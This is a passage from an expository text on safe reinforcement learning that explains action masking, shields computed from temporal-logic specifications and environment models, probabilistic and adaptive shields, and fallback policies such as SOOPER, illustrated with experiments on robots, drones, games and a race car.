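When the agent proposes to accelerate and a rule makes the delivery robot brake instead, the learning algorithm must record the action the robot carried out, the one the agent proposed, or both. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four options, and the agent learns something different from each. Suppose again that the agent values accelerating towards a pedestrian at 6 and braking at 4.

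| What the algorithm records | Effect on the estimates |
|---|---|
| Braking, with its actual result | The estimate for accelerating stays at 6, so the agent keeps proposing it |
| Accelerating, with the result of braking | The estimate for accelerating moves towards 4, so the two actions look equally good |
| Accelerating, with the result of braking and a penalty | The estimate for accelerating can fall below 4, so the agent learns to brake |
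| Both braking with its result and accelerating with a penalty | The agent learns about both actions |

With the same penalty and update size as in the earlier example, the agent again comes to prefer braking after four attempts, but this time none of the attempts ends in a collision.

In the drone experiments, recording the proposed action with a penalty led to the highest reward and the fewest overrides with both replacement and projection. It also beat the average of the unprotected agents. Recording the executed action helped with projection but made learning worse with replacement. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that this is because replacement changes the action more. On-policy algorithms assume that all their data comes from the current policy, and a replacement action may be one that the policy would hardly ever choose. Off-policy algorithms such as DQN can learn from actions that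 another policy chose, so they can record the executed action without this problem.

Another way to record a blocked action is to give the agent a large penalty and tell it that nothing else happened. Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in Catcher, a game similar to Pong, where they counted it as a catastrophe if the paddle exceeded a speed limit. A program blocked every action that would break the limit and told the agent that its state had not changed. After 400,000 actions, an unprotected agent performed almost as well as the protected one, but its total reward over training was about five times worse.

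A penalty can also teach the agent to avoid an action even where it is safe. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) studies agents that train without a mask and so keep trying invalid actions. As the network learns to avoid an action where it is invalid, the updates also lower the action's probability in unvisited states where it is valid. This happens because different states share parts of the network, which also causes catastrophic forgetting. Penalties for blocked actions could plausibly have the same effect. For example, a robot penalized for accelerating towards pedestrians might become reluctant to accelerate on an empty road.

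### Removing the rules after training

An agent trained under rules may depend on them. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) explains why masking gives an agent no direct training on the actions it was never allowed to take. A policy network gives each action a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The mask replaces a forbidden action's score with a huge negative number, such as minus 100 million, which makes the action's probability practically zero. As a result, the learning update makes no direct change to the original score. If engineers remove the mask, the agent uses that score again, even though training never directly corrected it.

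Huang and Ontañón measured the effect in a simple strategy game in which the agent collects resources. Most commands in the game are invalid, for example because they address an empty square. A randomly chosen square contains a usable unit 12.5% of the time on the smallest map and only about 0.35% on the largest. The researchers trained some agents with a mask that removed most invalid commands, then tested them without it. They trained other agents with no mask but a penalty for each invalid command. The table shows average reward per game over four training runs, with the best penalty size for each map.

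| Map | Mask in training and testing | Mask removed for testing | Penalty instead of mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 33.5 | 40.0 |
| 10 × 10 | 40.0 | 25.9 | 0.5 |
| 16 × 16 | 40.0 | 17.3 | 1.0 |
| 24 × 24 | 40.0 | 17.4 | 0.5 |

Without the mask, the agents lost more than half their reward on the two largest maps. On the 16 × 16 map, they gave commands to an invalid square about 165 times per game, in games of at most 200 steps. They had kept some of their skill but had not learned which commands to avoid. The agents trained with penalties did worse on all but the smallest map, because they hardly ever found a command that earned a reward. On the smallest map, the agents trained with the largest penalty stopped giving invalid commands but also collected nothing.

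An invalid command in this game only wastes a turn, so the experiment measures how much agents depend on a mask, not how dangerous they become without one. A robot with the same dependence would propose dangerous actions as soon as the rules were removed.

Even after training with rules that replace dangerous actions, an agent may still propose those actions, however the algorithm records the replacements. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) discuss two ways to record a replacement in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. If the algorithm assigns the safe action's reward to the dangerous action the agent proposed, the agent has no reason to stop proposing it, and the dangerous action may well be part of its final policy. If the agent receives a penalty instead, it learns that the action is bad, but nothing guarantees that it will never propose the action again. Alshiekh and colleagues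 conclude that the rules must stay active after training in both cases. Engineers therefore have to maintain them for as long as the agent is in use.

### Where handwritten rules fail

A list of forbidden actions permits any action that its writers didn't think to forbid. If the delivery robot's rules mention only cars, people and kerbs, they don't stop it from driving onto a frozen pond. Luo and colleagues found that building managers could easily judge whether a situation was acceptable but struggled to list every limit in advance, having never had to express their knowledge so precisely. The opposite approach is to forbid every action unless a check has shown it to be safe. Krasowski and colleagues define their safety check this way, so it may reject a safe action but never accepts an unsafe one. However, this requires a model that covers everything relevant to safety. Like a list, the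 check can't guard against a danger that was left out.

Rules also rely on correct perception. Nikonova and colleagues read the positions of objects from the game's memory, so their experiments did not test what happens when a camera misses a car. If the delivery robot meets 5,000 pedestrians at close range during training and its detector misses one in 1,000, the rule about pedestrians will fail to apply in five encounters on average, even if the rule is well written.

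In the cooling trials, Luo and colleagues found some sensors stuck on one value, some whose readings suddenly jumped, and some that used different units from the limits. If an upper limit of 45 is in degrees Fahrenheit and the sensor reports Celsius, water at 20°C (68°F) passes the check. Calibration errors can also make a limit too strict or too loose. In one example, a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, so a setting of 47°F produced water at 45°F, the permitted maximum. The agent learned to correct for this difference. A fixed rule that capped the chiller's setting at 45°F would have wasted energy by cooling the water to 43°F, and with the opposite error it would have let the water get too warm.

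Some rules forbid useful actions. In Ms. Pac-Man, the player can sometimes eat the ghosts for extra points, so a rule that always keeps the agent away from them reduces its reward. In the cooling trials, the existing controller several times chose settings that the agent would also have chosen if the limits had allowed it. The engineers worked with Trane to relax those limits. Overly strict rules can make an agent useless, and Krasowski and colleagues give the example of a car that stays at the side of the road forever.

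Abel and colleagues prune actions using a person's estimates of each action's value, which must be wrong by at most β. The program forbids any action whose estimate is more than 2β below the highest estimate. This never removes the best action, because its estimate is at most β too low and the highest estimate is at most β too high. By similar reasoning, no permitted action is more than 4β worse than the best one. If β is 1 and the estimates for braking, waiting and turning are 4, 3 and 1.5, the program permits braking and waiting and forbids turning. However, losses of up to 4β can add up over many steps. The person must also know how accurate the estimates are, which is hard in a new environment.

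Finally, a rule that looks one step ahead may intervene too late. A delivery robot that travels at 2 metres per second and can slow down by 1 metre per second each second needs 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 metres to stop. Because it decides only once a second, it may travel another 2 metres before it starts to brake. A rule that forbids driving on when a person is within 1 metre therefore cannot prevent a collision. A threshold of just over 4 metres is enough if the person stands still. Abel and colleagues similarly note that a last-second override can save a car only if it is moving slowly.

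Engineers can write such a calculation into a rule when the danger is as simple as a stopping distance, but this is much harder when several moving objects can trap the agent. Nikonova and colleagues suggest that this difficulty is why deaths fell less in some games. In Ms. Pac-Man, they say, the agent has to plan several steps ahead to avoid positions it can't escape. In Freeway, too, the agent sometimes has no way left to avoid a car. The cooling system had a similar problem over a longer period. A chiller was not supposed to switch on and off more than once every two hours, so the agent could turn one off only if the remaining chillers would be enough for the next two hours. But its networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. Luo and colleagues therefore wrote separate rules for this decision instead of using the networks, based on expert advice and past data. Where no expert can supply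 such a rule, a program needs a model of the environment to work out which actions lead into a trap.

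## Shields computed from rules and a model of the environment

Suppose a car is travelling at speed 3 towards a cliff, with 5 cells of road left. At each step it changes its speed by +1, 0 or −1 and then moves that many cells at its new speed. A rule that checks only the next step permits all three choices, because the car would move 4, 3 or 2 cells and still be on the road. But only braking leaves enough room to stop. A car that brakes at every step from speed v moves v − 1 cells, then v − 2, and so on down to zero, for a total of v(v − 1)/2 cells.

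| Choice | New speed | Cells left | Cells needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Keep the same speed | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Brake | 2 | 3 | 1 |

A shield is a program that blocks actions that could lead to a state where the agent can no longer be sure of staying safe. Engineers supply rules stating what must never happen and a model of how the environment can respond to each action. Another program uses these to work out which actions keep the agent able to stay safe, and the shield overrides all others.

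For the car, a short formula identifies the traps. Most environments have no such formula, so the program works backwards from the accidents, as Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues explain in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025). It first marks every state in which the car has gone over the edge. Then, in repeated rounds, it marks each state in which all three choices lead to a marked state. The first round marks speed 2 with no cells left, since even braking moves the car one more cell. The second round marks speed 3 with 2 cells left, because braking leads to the state just marked and the other two choices lead over the edge. The program stops when a round marks nothing new. Its running time grows in proportion to the size of the model.

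### A game against the environment

The environment may respond in more than one way. Suppose a tailwind can push a moving car one extra cell at any step. In the worst case, stopping from speed 3 then takes 5 cells instead of 3. The car in the example can still stop, but only if it brakes now and at every step after that. If it had only 4 cells left, its state would count as lost, even though the wind might never blow.

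Alshiekh and colleagues turn this worst-case reasoning into a general construction. One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent opens and closes the inlet valve and has to learn how to save energy, without knowing how energy use depends on the water level. The construction has four steps:

1. Engineers write the safety specification in linear temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of events. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". G(level < 100) therefore forbids an overflow, and G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)) requires a valve that has just closed to stay closed for two more seconds.
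2. They describe the environment in a coarse model with a limited number of states. The tank gains 1 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open and loses 0 to 1 litres per second at all times. The model needs no probabilities and can leave out energy use, but it must include everything the real tank can do to the water level.
3. A program combines the specification and the model into a game. The environment chooses what happens to the water, and the agent chooses what to do with the valve. The agent loses if the specification is ever broken.
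4. The program computes the winning region, which is the set of states from which the agent can avoid losing forever, whatever the environment does. The shield permits an action only if every possible result lies in this region.

The game for the tank has 602 states, and the resulting shield blocks opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Once open, the valve must stay open for three seconds, which can add 6 litres, so opening it at 94 litres could fill the tank to 100. The 93-litre limit follows from the specification and the model, so no engineer had to work it out.

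The specification must be a safety property, meaning that any violation shows up after a finite number of steps. "The robot never hits anyone" is a safety property, but "the robot eventually delivers the parcel" isn't, because no matter how many steps have passed, the robot might still deliver the parcel.

### A list of safe actions, or a correction afterwards

A preemptive shield, or pre-shield, masks unsafe actions and gives the agent a list of safe ones. A post-posed shield, or post-shield, replaces an unsafe action after the agent proposes it.

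A pre-shield requires a learning algorithm that accepts an action mask. A post-shield works with any algorithm, and even with a policy that has stopped learning, but its replacements can slow exploration. Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent submit a ranked list of actions to preserve more of its preferences. The shield carries out the first safe action on the list and picks its own replacement only if they are all unsafe.

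They prove two properties for both kinds of shield. The first, correctness, means that from the first training step the agent never breaks the specification and always has at least one action available. This requires that the agent start inside the winning region and that the environment behave as the model permits. If the real tank ever gains 3 litres in a second, the guarantee no longer holds.

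The second property is minimum interference. The shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and the observations so far, that action would create a risk of violation that no later choice could remove. This property also depends on the model. If the model includes a tailwind but the real road is sheltered, the shield makes the car brake earlier than necessary.

The usual proofs that a learning algorithm converges still hold with a shield, provided the shield's corrections follow a fixed pattern and the agent can observe any information the shield stores, such as how long ago the valve moved.

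### What the first experiments measured

Alshiekh and colleagues compared agents with and without shields on five tasks.

| Task | What the shield had to prevent | Time to compute the shield | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9 × 9 grid | Hitting a wall; staying on a bomb for more than two steps | 2 seconds | Only unshielded agents had episodes with negative reward |
| Robot on a 15 × 9 grid | Hitting a wall or a moving opponent | 0.6 seconds | Only unshielded agents had episodes with negative reward |
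| Simulated car driving round a block | Hitting a wall | 2 seconds | No crashes with the shield; the unshielded agent still crashed at the end of training |
| Seaquest, an Atari submarine game | Running out of oxygen; surfacing without divers while oxygen remained | Not reported | No violations, and about the same score as without the shield |
| Hot-water tank | Overflowing; running dry; moving the valve too soon | Under 1 second | Both agents found the best policy, the shielded one much sooner |

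The shields prevented harm and often sped up learning. On the smaller grid, an unshielded agent with a large penalty for unsafe actions never reached the top reward, while a shielded agent did. On the larger grid, the only agent to find the shortest path ranked three actions at each step and received no penalty for corrections.

Both grid shields used exact models, so those experiments show how well a shield works when its model is right. The tasks were also small, and the time needed to compute a shield in advance grows exponentially with the number of features in the model. If a delivery robot can be in 1,000 positions at 10 speeds, and each of five pedestrians can be in 1,000 positions, there are 10¹⁹ combinations.

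One way to reduce the work is to leave out features that don't affect safety, such as the parcel's destination. Another is to analyse only the situations the agent may soon face. In *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020) do this while the agent is still carrying out its previous decision. A robot moving down a corridor doesn't have to choose a direction until it reaches the end, which leaves time to calculate the risk of each turn. They tested the method on a two-player version of the game Snake.

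Shields for continuous measurements may also need a lot of computation at every step. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) added a shield to five trained navigation policies. The shield eliminated collisions and overrode only 5% to 11% of actions, but it had to check every action, which created a 31- to 40-fold computing overhead. They reduce this overhead by proving in advance where the policy is safe and switching the shield off there. This method suits a finished policy better than one that is still learning, because each update to the network could invalidate the proof.

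### Shields that permit a small risk

A worst-case shield treats a one-in-a-million event like a likely one. A delivery drone can't rule out a collision with an aircraft that flies erratically, so a worst-case shield might never let it take off. Probabilistic shields use a model with probabilities and block an action only if its risk exceeds a threshold ε. The risk of action a in state s over the next h steps is

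risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min over a′ of risk(s′, a′, h − 1)

The sum covers all possible next states s′. An unsafe state has a risk of 1, and any other state has a risk of 0 when no steps remain. Taking the minimum assumes that the agent behaves as safely as possible after the current action. The number of steps is usually limited, because almost any small risk becomes a near-certainty if the agent runs forever.

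Some shields compare each action with the safest one available instead of using a fixed limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) computed such shields for the game Pac-Man with the model checker Storm, a program that calculates the probability that a system meets a specification. In one version of this rule, a setting of 0.5 blocks any action that is more than twice as risky as the safest one.

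Könighofer and colleagues showed the effect of the threshold with a simulated drone that delivers parcels between buildings. In each cell, the wind has a 5% chance of blowing the drone off course. They looked 20 steps ahead and compared thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05 with no shield. Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes during training. The unshielded drone learned the shortest route, through a narrow gap. With a threshold of 0.03 or 0.05, the drone still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from the walls. With a threshold of 0, it went all the way round a building and received less reward.

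The two shields that permitted some risk also led to faster learning and higher reward than no shield or the strictest one. They blocked the worst routes, which left the agent less to search, but kept the good ones open. This result depends on the layout, because all three shields would have forced the long detour if the only gap had been too risky for both thresholds.

### Why a limit on each action does not limit the total

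A threshold of 10% per action doesn't keep the total risk at 10%, because the shield's calculation doesn't count the risks the agent has already taken. Könighofer and colleagues give an example with four steps. At each step, the agent can choose a harmless action or one with a 10% chance of an accident. To keep the total risk at 10%, it can take the risky action only once. But at every step, the shield calculates that one risky action followed by harmless ones carries a risk of 10%, so it permits the risky action each time. An agent that always takes it has an accident with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

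Keeping a record of past risks helps, but *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the permitted risk is above zero, there are environments in which no shield can both keep risk within the limit and permit every safe policy. A worst-case shield, which allows no violations, can do both.

A variation on their example shows why. Suppose chance sends the delivery robot down one of two streets, each with probability 50%. Each street has a shortcut with a 2% risk of a crash, and the total risk must not exceed 1%. Taking the shortcut on only one of the streets gives a total risk of 0.5 × 2% = 1%, which is within the limit, but taking it on both gives 2%. When the robot proposes the shortcut on the first street, whether the shield should allow it depends on what the robot would have done on the second, which the shield never observes.

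Heck and colleagues describe three compromises:

- An optimistic shield assumes the safest behaviour on the street the robot didn't enter. It permits both shortcuts, so the total risk can reach 2%.
- A pessimistic shield assumes the riskiest behaviour there. It blocks both shortcuts, including for a robot that would have stayed within the limit.
- A saturated shield permits the shortcut on one street, fixed in advance, and blocks it on the other. The total stays at 1%, and the shield can't permit anything more without breaking the limit.

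They build towards a saturated shield by first permitting only the safest actions, then adding choices the agent has proposed, one at a time. They add a choice only if the worst policy the shield would then permit still meets the limit. The shield may change only between episodes, so it blocks a new choice the first time and can permit it from the next episode onwards. Changing the shield during an episode could break the limit, because the robot would be allowed to take whichever shortcut it happened to reach.

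In the experiments, the pessimistic shield permitted no more than a shield that allows only the safest actions. The step-by-step shields permitted much more while keeping their guarantee, but they could need many recorded choices. The order in which choices are added also matters, since a useless risky choice added early can use up the allowance for a useful one.

### Learning the model while the shield is active

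All these guarantees depend on having a correct model before learning starts, yet people often use reinforcement learning because they don't have one. Alshiekh and colleagues call this the main downside of their approach and argue that it is unavoidable. The model only has to cover what matters for safety, which is often simpler than the task. But as with handwritten rules, the shield can't guard against a danger that the model leaves out or the sensors miss.

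Engineers may know what can happen after each action without knowing how likely it is. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start from this partial knowledge and estimate the probabilities from the agent's experience. The program counts how often each action led to each next state. After every 1,000 episodes, it turns the counts into a range for each probability and computes a new shield.

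A shield can be based on the worst or the best case within the ranges. Suppose the data put an action's risk between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the lower figure and allows it. As data accumulate, the ranges narrow and the two shields' decisions become more similar.

The robust shield can prevent the agent from gathering the data that would correct the shield. It treats an action nobody has tried like one known to be dangerous and blocks both. Because the agent then never takes the untried action, that action's range stays wide, and the shield may keep blocking it forever even if it is safe.

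Brorholt and colleagues deal with this by letting the agent bypass the shield at 5% of steps, when it picks at random from all actions, including the blocked ones. When they restricted these random choices to permitted actions, the agents missed better routes in two of the five test environments. Bypassing the shield is acceptable if accidents are merely expensive, but it defeats the shield's purpose if they are catastrophic, because an agent that takes 100 steps per episode makes about five unprotected choices in each episode.

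The robust shield is also weak during the first 1,000 episodes. With no data, almost every action looks too risky, so the shield usually falls back on permitting any action whose estimated safety is within one percentage point of the best. If all the estimates are equally poor, this rule excludes very few actions. Even so, in most of the environments, total violations during training were about the same as with a shield that knew the true probabilities.

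The disadvantage of not knowing the model was clearest in Gravity, an environment where the agent earns rewards for visiting checkpoints near a gravity well that can pull it in. After training, the unshielded agent earned 30.4 points on average but ended up in an unsafe state in 99.2% of episodes. With a shield based on the true model, the agent earned 19.9 points and ended up in an unsafe state in 4.5% of episodes. With the adaptive shield, it was about as safe (3.9%) but earned less than half as much (8.3 points).

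The results also depended on how far ahead the shield looked. The next table shows the adaptive shield's results after training in Gravity and Crossroads. In Crossroads, the agent chooses between a safe road and a riskier one with higher rewards, then follows the chosen road for 100 steps.

| Steps ahead | Reward in Gravity | Unsafe episodes in Gravity | Unsafe episodes in Crossroads |
|---|---|---|---|
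| 6 | 24.6 | 47.1% | 40.1% |
| 50 | 19.4 | 13.2% | 40.1% |
| 100 | 8.3 | 4.0% | 0% |
| 200 | 1.2 | 1.5% | 0% |

In Crossroads, a shield that looked ahead 75 steps or fewer let the agent take the risky road. To set this limit, engineers therefore need to know how long a danger can take to develop in the environment.

A robust shield wasn't always safer than an optimistic one. In an aircraft task, the agent soon found a mediocre route and collected data on it. The less familiar routes had wider ranges and so looked riskier, which led the robust shield to keep the agent on the mediocre route. An optimistic shield let it try the other routes, some of which were safer.

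### Collecting the data first

Engineers can avoid the exploration problem by collecting data on every action before learning starts. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, take between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state from a simulator. They calculate ranges that, with 95% confidence, contain all the true probabilities, then compute a shield that keeps the total risk below a limit for any probabilities within those ranges. The safety guarantee therefore holds with 95% confidence during and after learning.

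The agent has a budget that limits its total risk. Before each step, it assigns a new budget to each possible next state. The average of these budgets, weighted by the least favourable probabilities in the ranges, must not exceed the current budget. In the example with two streets, the robot starts with a budget of 1%. It can assign 2% to the first street and 0% to the second, which average 1%. It may then take the shortcut on the first street but not on the second. The agent commits to a plan for both streets before it knows which one it will enter, and this supplies the information that was missing in Heck and colleagues' setting. Under some technical conditions, the shield permits only safe policies, including one that earns practically as much reward as any policy that is safe for every model in the ranges.

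The experiments covered two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs, and Pac-Man. The robust shields met the required safety level. Shields that treated the observed frequencies as the true probabilities often fell short of it when the number of samples was small or moderate, although they tended to earn more reward. With few samples, the robust shields were overly cautious, and in one version of Pac-Man the ranges were too wide to construct any shield. Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, too few to check a small risk precisely, so the proof is stronger evidence than the measurements.

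Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also assume either that engineers know every possible result of each action or that every possible result has at least a known minimum probability, because no number of harmless samples can rule out a rare crash.

This approach replaces a hand-built model with a simulator, which must also be accurate. Without a simulator, the samples would have to come from the real world, and testing every action in every state would mean driving the robot towards pedestrians at least ten times. Records of earlier trips could supply some of the data, but they would contain few dangerous actions if the drivers were careful.

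### Tools for building shields

Engineers who understand their environment well may still be unable to describe it in the form a shield needs. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) name this and a lack of software as two practical barriers to shielding. Their program Tempest, built on Storm, computes shields for environments that involve chance, but users previously had to convert its output by hand. A new library, TempestPy, connects Tempest to Gymnasium, a standard Python interface for reinforcement learning.

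The user supplies a model, a safety property and a threshold. Tempest calculates the risk of every action in every state once, before training, and TempestPy then masks or replaces actions whose risk exceeds the threshold. If every action in a state exceeds it, the shield permits the least risky ones. The model can treat other agents as opponents who always do the worst thing possible, while still using probabilities for effects such as wind or a slippery floor.

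For users who can't write models, the researchers created Minigrid Safe, a set of grid worlds with slippery tiles and moving opponents. The software generates the model for each world automatically. In one world, the agent has to reach a goal beside a pool of lava and has a 10% chance of slipping on each slippery tile. With a shield set to a threshold of 0.01 or 0.001, the agent learned quickly and rarely fell in. Without one, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but fell in throughout training. In a second world, with a patrolling opponent and a threshold of 0, the shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided capture, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent effectively. Both results are averages over five training runs.

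Tempest checks each action separately, so a threshold of 0.01 doesn't limit the risk of a whole episode to 1%. The risks of the individual actions add up, as in the four-step example. With a threshold of 0, they add up to zero.

The automatic models are correct because the same software defines both the world and its model. No software defines a city street, so engineers have to write its model themselves, along with a function that translates the robot's sensor readings into the model's states. Tempest also has to list every state individually, which limits it to small models. If engineers can't write a suitable model but have a slow, reliable controller for the same robot, they can hand control to it whenever the learner's next action might be unsafe.

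## Handing control to a cautious fallback policy

A fallback policy is a cautious policy that engineers already have when learning starts. For the delivery robot, it might be a program that drives at walking pace and stops whenever someone comes within five metres. It delivers few parcels, but it can take over whenever the learner's next action may be unsafe. Like a shield, it overrides individual actions, but engineers don't need to write a complete model of the environment.

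### Where a cautious policy comes from

Many machines already run on a reliable handwritten controller. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) gives the examples of a stable robot-arm controller that wastes energy and a routing program that always delivers but ignores fuel costs. The paper uses such controllers to guarantee that an already trained policy reaches its goal, but they can also protect an agent during training.

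*A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments* (Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta, 2024) tests a handwritten fallback in small grid worlds with a moving obstacle. The fallback moves the agent out of the obstacle's path and then waits. A classifier triggers the fallback. To train the classifier, the researchers let an agent collide freely for 4,000 episodes in a practice grid, then labelled the states that had led to a collision within two steps.

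The agent then learned in three new grids, for 2,000 episodes each. With one learning algorithm, the fallback reduced the share of episodes that ended in a collision from 28.7% to 6.2% in the first grid, from 14.8% to 3.2% in the second, and from 12.9% to 4.8% in the third. The agent still collided in 124 episodes in the first grid, partly because the classifier sometimes misses a danger. The comparison slightly favours the fallback, because only the fallback could make the agent stand still.

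If nobody can write a controller, engineers can train a cautious policy in a simulator or on earlier data. Wendl and colleagues did both. In the simulator, they randomly varied physical properties such as friction and penalised the policy wherever the variants gave different predictions of what would happen next, so it learned to avoid situations with doubtful outcomes. With recorded data, they learned a model of the environment and penalised the policy wherever the model's predictions were uncertain. Roughly ten minutes of driving, or 25,000 recorded steps, was enough for a small race car.

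### Starting from a copy of human behaviour

People can also demonstrate the task. Imitation learning then trains a policy to choose the action the person chose in each recorded state. For continuous actions such as steering, it solves

minimise Σ (π(sₜ) − aₜ)²

where aₜ is the person's action in state sₜ and π(sₜ) is the policy's. Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2018), in *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems*, explain that this produces stable behaviour quickly, because the agent sees examples of good actions and doesn't have to find them by chance. A delivery robot that copies a careful driver already brakes for pedestrians on its first trip.

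The copy is reliable only in situations similar to those the driver met. A careful driver never lets the robot drift to the edge of a kerb, so the recordings don't show how to steer back from there. If the copy makes a small steering mistake in 1% of its decisions, the chance of at least one mistake in a trip with 100 decisions is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A mistake can take the robot somewhere the driver never went, where another mistake is more likely. To fill such gaps for a simulated drone that had to land on a small platform, Goecks and colleagues had a person take over whenever the copy went wrong and let the drone learn from these corrections. For the same amount of human interaction, adding corrections worked better than demonstrations alone and needed 32% less data on average.

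Even a perfect copy becomes dangerous again if reinforcement learning changes it. To deliver faster than the driver did, the robot has to try actions the driver never took. Yang and colleagues point out that an agent that fine-tunes a trained policy in the real world inevitably faces uncertainty outside the region known to be safe. Further training can also erase the network's cautious behavior, as happened to the agents in Pong. Engineers can therefore train one copy and keep another unchanged as a fallback.

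### The switching test in SOOPER

SOOPER, the method that Wendl and colleagues propose in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, keeps the cautious policy unchanged and checks at every step whether that policy could still finish the episode within the cost budget. The name stands for "Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL". Each round of training has four steps:

1. The program trains several neural networks on all the data so far to predict the next state, the reward and the cost. The more their predictions differ, the more uncertain the model is.
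2. It estimates the total cost of taking an action and then following the fallback until the end of the episode. To make this estimate pessimistic, it adds an extra cost wherever the model is uncertain.
3. It trains the learner inside the model, where accidents harm nobody.
4. It runs one episode in the real environment. At each step, the learner proposes an action, and the program carries it out only if it passes the switching test. Otherwise, the fallback chooses the action.

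The pessimistic estimate is

Q_c(s, a) = E[ Σ γᵗ (c(sₜ, aₜ) + λσ(sₜ, aₜ)) ]

where c is the predicted cost of a step, σ is the model's uncertainty, and λ sets how heavily uncertainty counts. Ignoring discounting, the switching test is

cost so far + Q_c(s, a) < d

Suppose the budget d is 10 and the robot has used 6. If the estimate for the learner's action is 3, the total is 9, so the learner acts. If the estimate is 5, the total is 11, so the fallback takes over.

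An estimate of 5 might consist of 2 units of predicted cost and 3 units added for uncertainty. When additional data reduces the uncertainty part to 1, the estimate falls to 3 and the same action fits within the budget. The learner can therefore take more actions as the model improves, without any change in the budget.

The program only has to rely on the learner for one step, because the estimate assumes that the fallback takes over straight afterwards. The test also counts the safety cost already incurred, unlike shields that check each action separately.

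However, the budget limits only the average cost, and engineers can't ban an action by setting the budget to zero. The costs and the uncertainty can't be negative, so their total is never below zero and the learner would never act. Wendl and colleagues leave limits on the probability of entering particular states to future work.

### Why simulated episodes end at the handover

When the learner trains inside the model, an episode ends as soon as the switching test fails. The learner then receives one last reward, a pessimistic estimate of what the fallback would earn from that point on.

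Suppose the fallback would earn 4 points from a junction. A reckless shortcut would earn 12 but fails the test, so the learner gets only the fallback's 4 points for proposing it. A careful shortcut passes the test and earns 7, so the learner comes to prefer it. The learner leaves the junction to the fallback only if no permitted route is worth more than 4. Because the safety limit is built into the simulated task, engineers can use an ordinary learning algorithm with no separate constraint.

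Wendl and colleagues tested letting simulated episodes continue after the handover. In a pole-balancing task and a car task, the measured level of unsafe behavior stayed high and the agent didn't reach the best safe performance, because nothing in its training showed that the fallback had taken over. When episodes ended at the handover, the agent used the fallback less and less as training went on.

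The simulated reward also includes a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. Data from these states reduces the uncertainty, so more actions pass the switching test. With SOOPER, the delivery robot explores while it learns to deliver. Some earlier methods did this exploration in a separate phase that ignored the task, which could mean weeks without useful deliveries.

### What the safety theorem assumes

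Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER keeps the expected cost within the budget in every episode of training. They also prove that the total reward lost, compared with the best safe policy, grows more slowly than the number of episodes. Both results rely on these assumptions:

- Random disturbances are independent from one step to the next and follow a bell curve.
- A small change in the state or action has only a limited effect on the next state, the reward and the cost, and the size of this limit is known.
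- The environment is regular enough to learn from limited data, and the model's uncertainty ranges contain the truth.
- The fallback stays within the budget in every environment that fits what the engineers knew at the start. From any state, it also costs no more than the best safe policy would.

The second assumption fails for the delivery robot, whose cost jumps from 0 to 1 when it touches something. Some of the paper's test tasks count collisions in the same way. The third assumption is also uncertain, because several neural networks can agree on a wrong prediction. Wendl and colleagues tested how much the bell curve matters by adding a random disturbance of up to 0.25 to every action, on a scale from −1 to 1. SOOPER still met its constraints.

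The fourth assumption matters most. The theorem shows how to learn safely from a safe policy, but engineers still have to find that policy.

### Results in simulation and on a race car

Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with three other methods on five simulated tasks, including navigation among obstacles. For each task, they started every method from the same cautious policy, which they had trained in a simulator with slightly wrong physics. One of the three, SAILR, also hands over control. It does so when the learner's action has a sufficiently higher expected future cost than the fallback's, as Malaniya and colleagues describe. The other two, CRPO and Primal-Dual, adjust the policy to meet the constraint but don't guarantee safety during learning.

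SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout training on all five tasks, and its final reward matched or exceeded that of every other method that did so. Wendl and colleagues report that in a further task, swinging up a pole using only camera images, SOOPER was the only method to satisfy the constraint throughout. Starting from a cautious policy was therefore not enough to keep training safe.

They also trained a real remote-controlled race car that made 60 decisions a second. It had to reach a goal behind three tyres, with a higher cost for hitting a tyre at high speed than for touching it gently. The fallback came from a physics simulator. In five training runs, SOOPER ended with roughly twice the fallback's reward and kept the average cost within the budget throughout. It also improved safely on a fallback trained on the ten minutes of recorded driving. This is good evidence that the method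 can work outside a simulator, but averages don't show whether the car ever hit a tyre hard.

### Recovery RL learns when to hand over

SOOPER starts with a cautious policy, while Recovery RL learns one from examples of harm. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, divide the agent into a task policy, which pursues the reward, and a recovery policy, which tries to avoid violations. A third network, the safety critic, estimates the risk of each action:

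Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) × γ_risk × E[Q_risk(s′, a′)]

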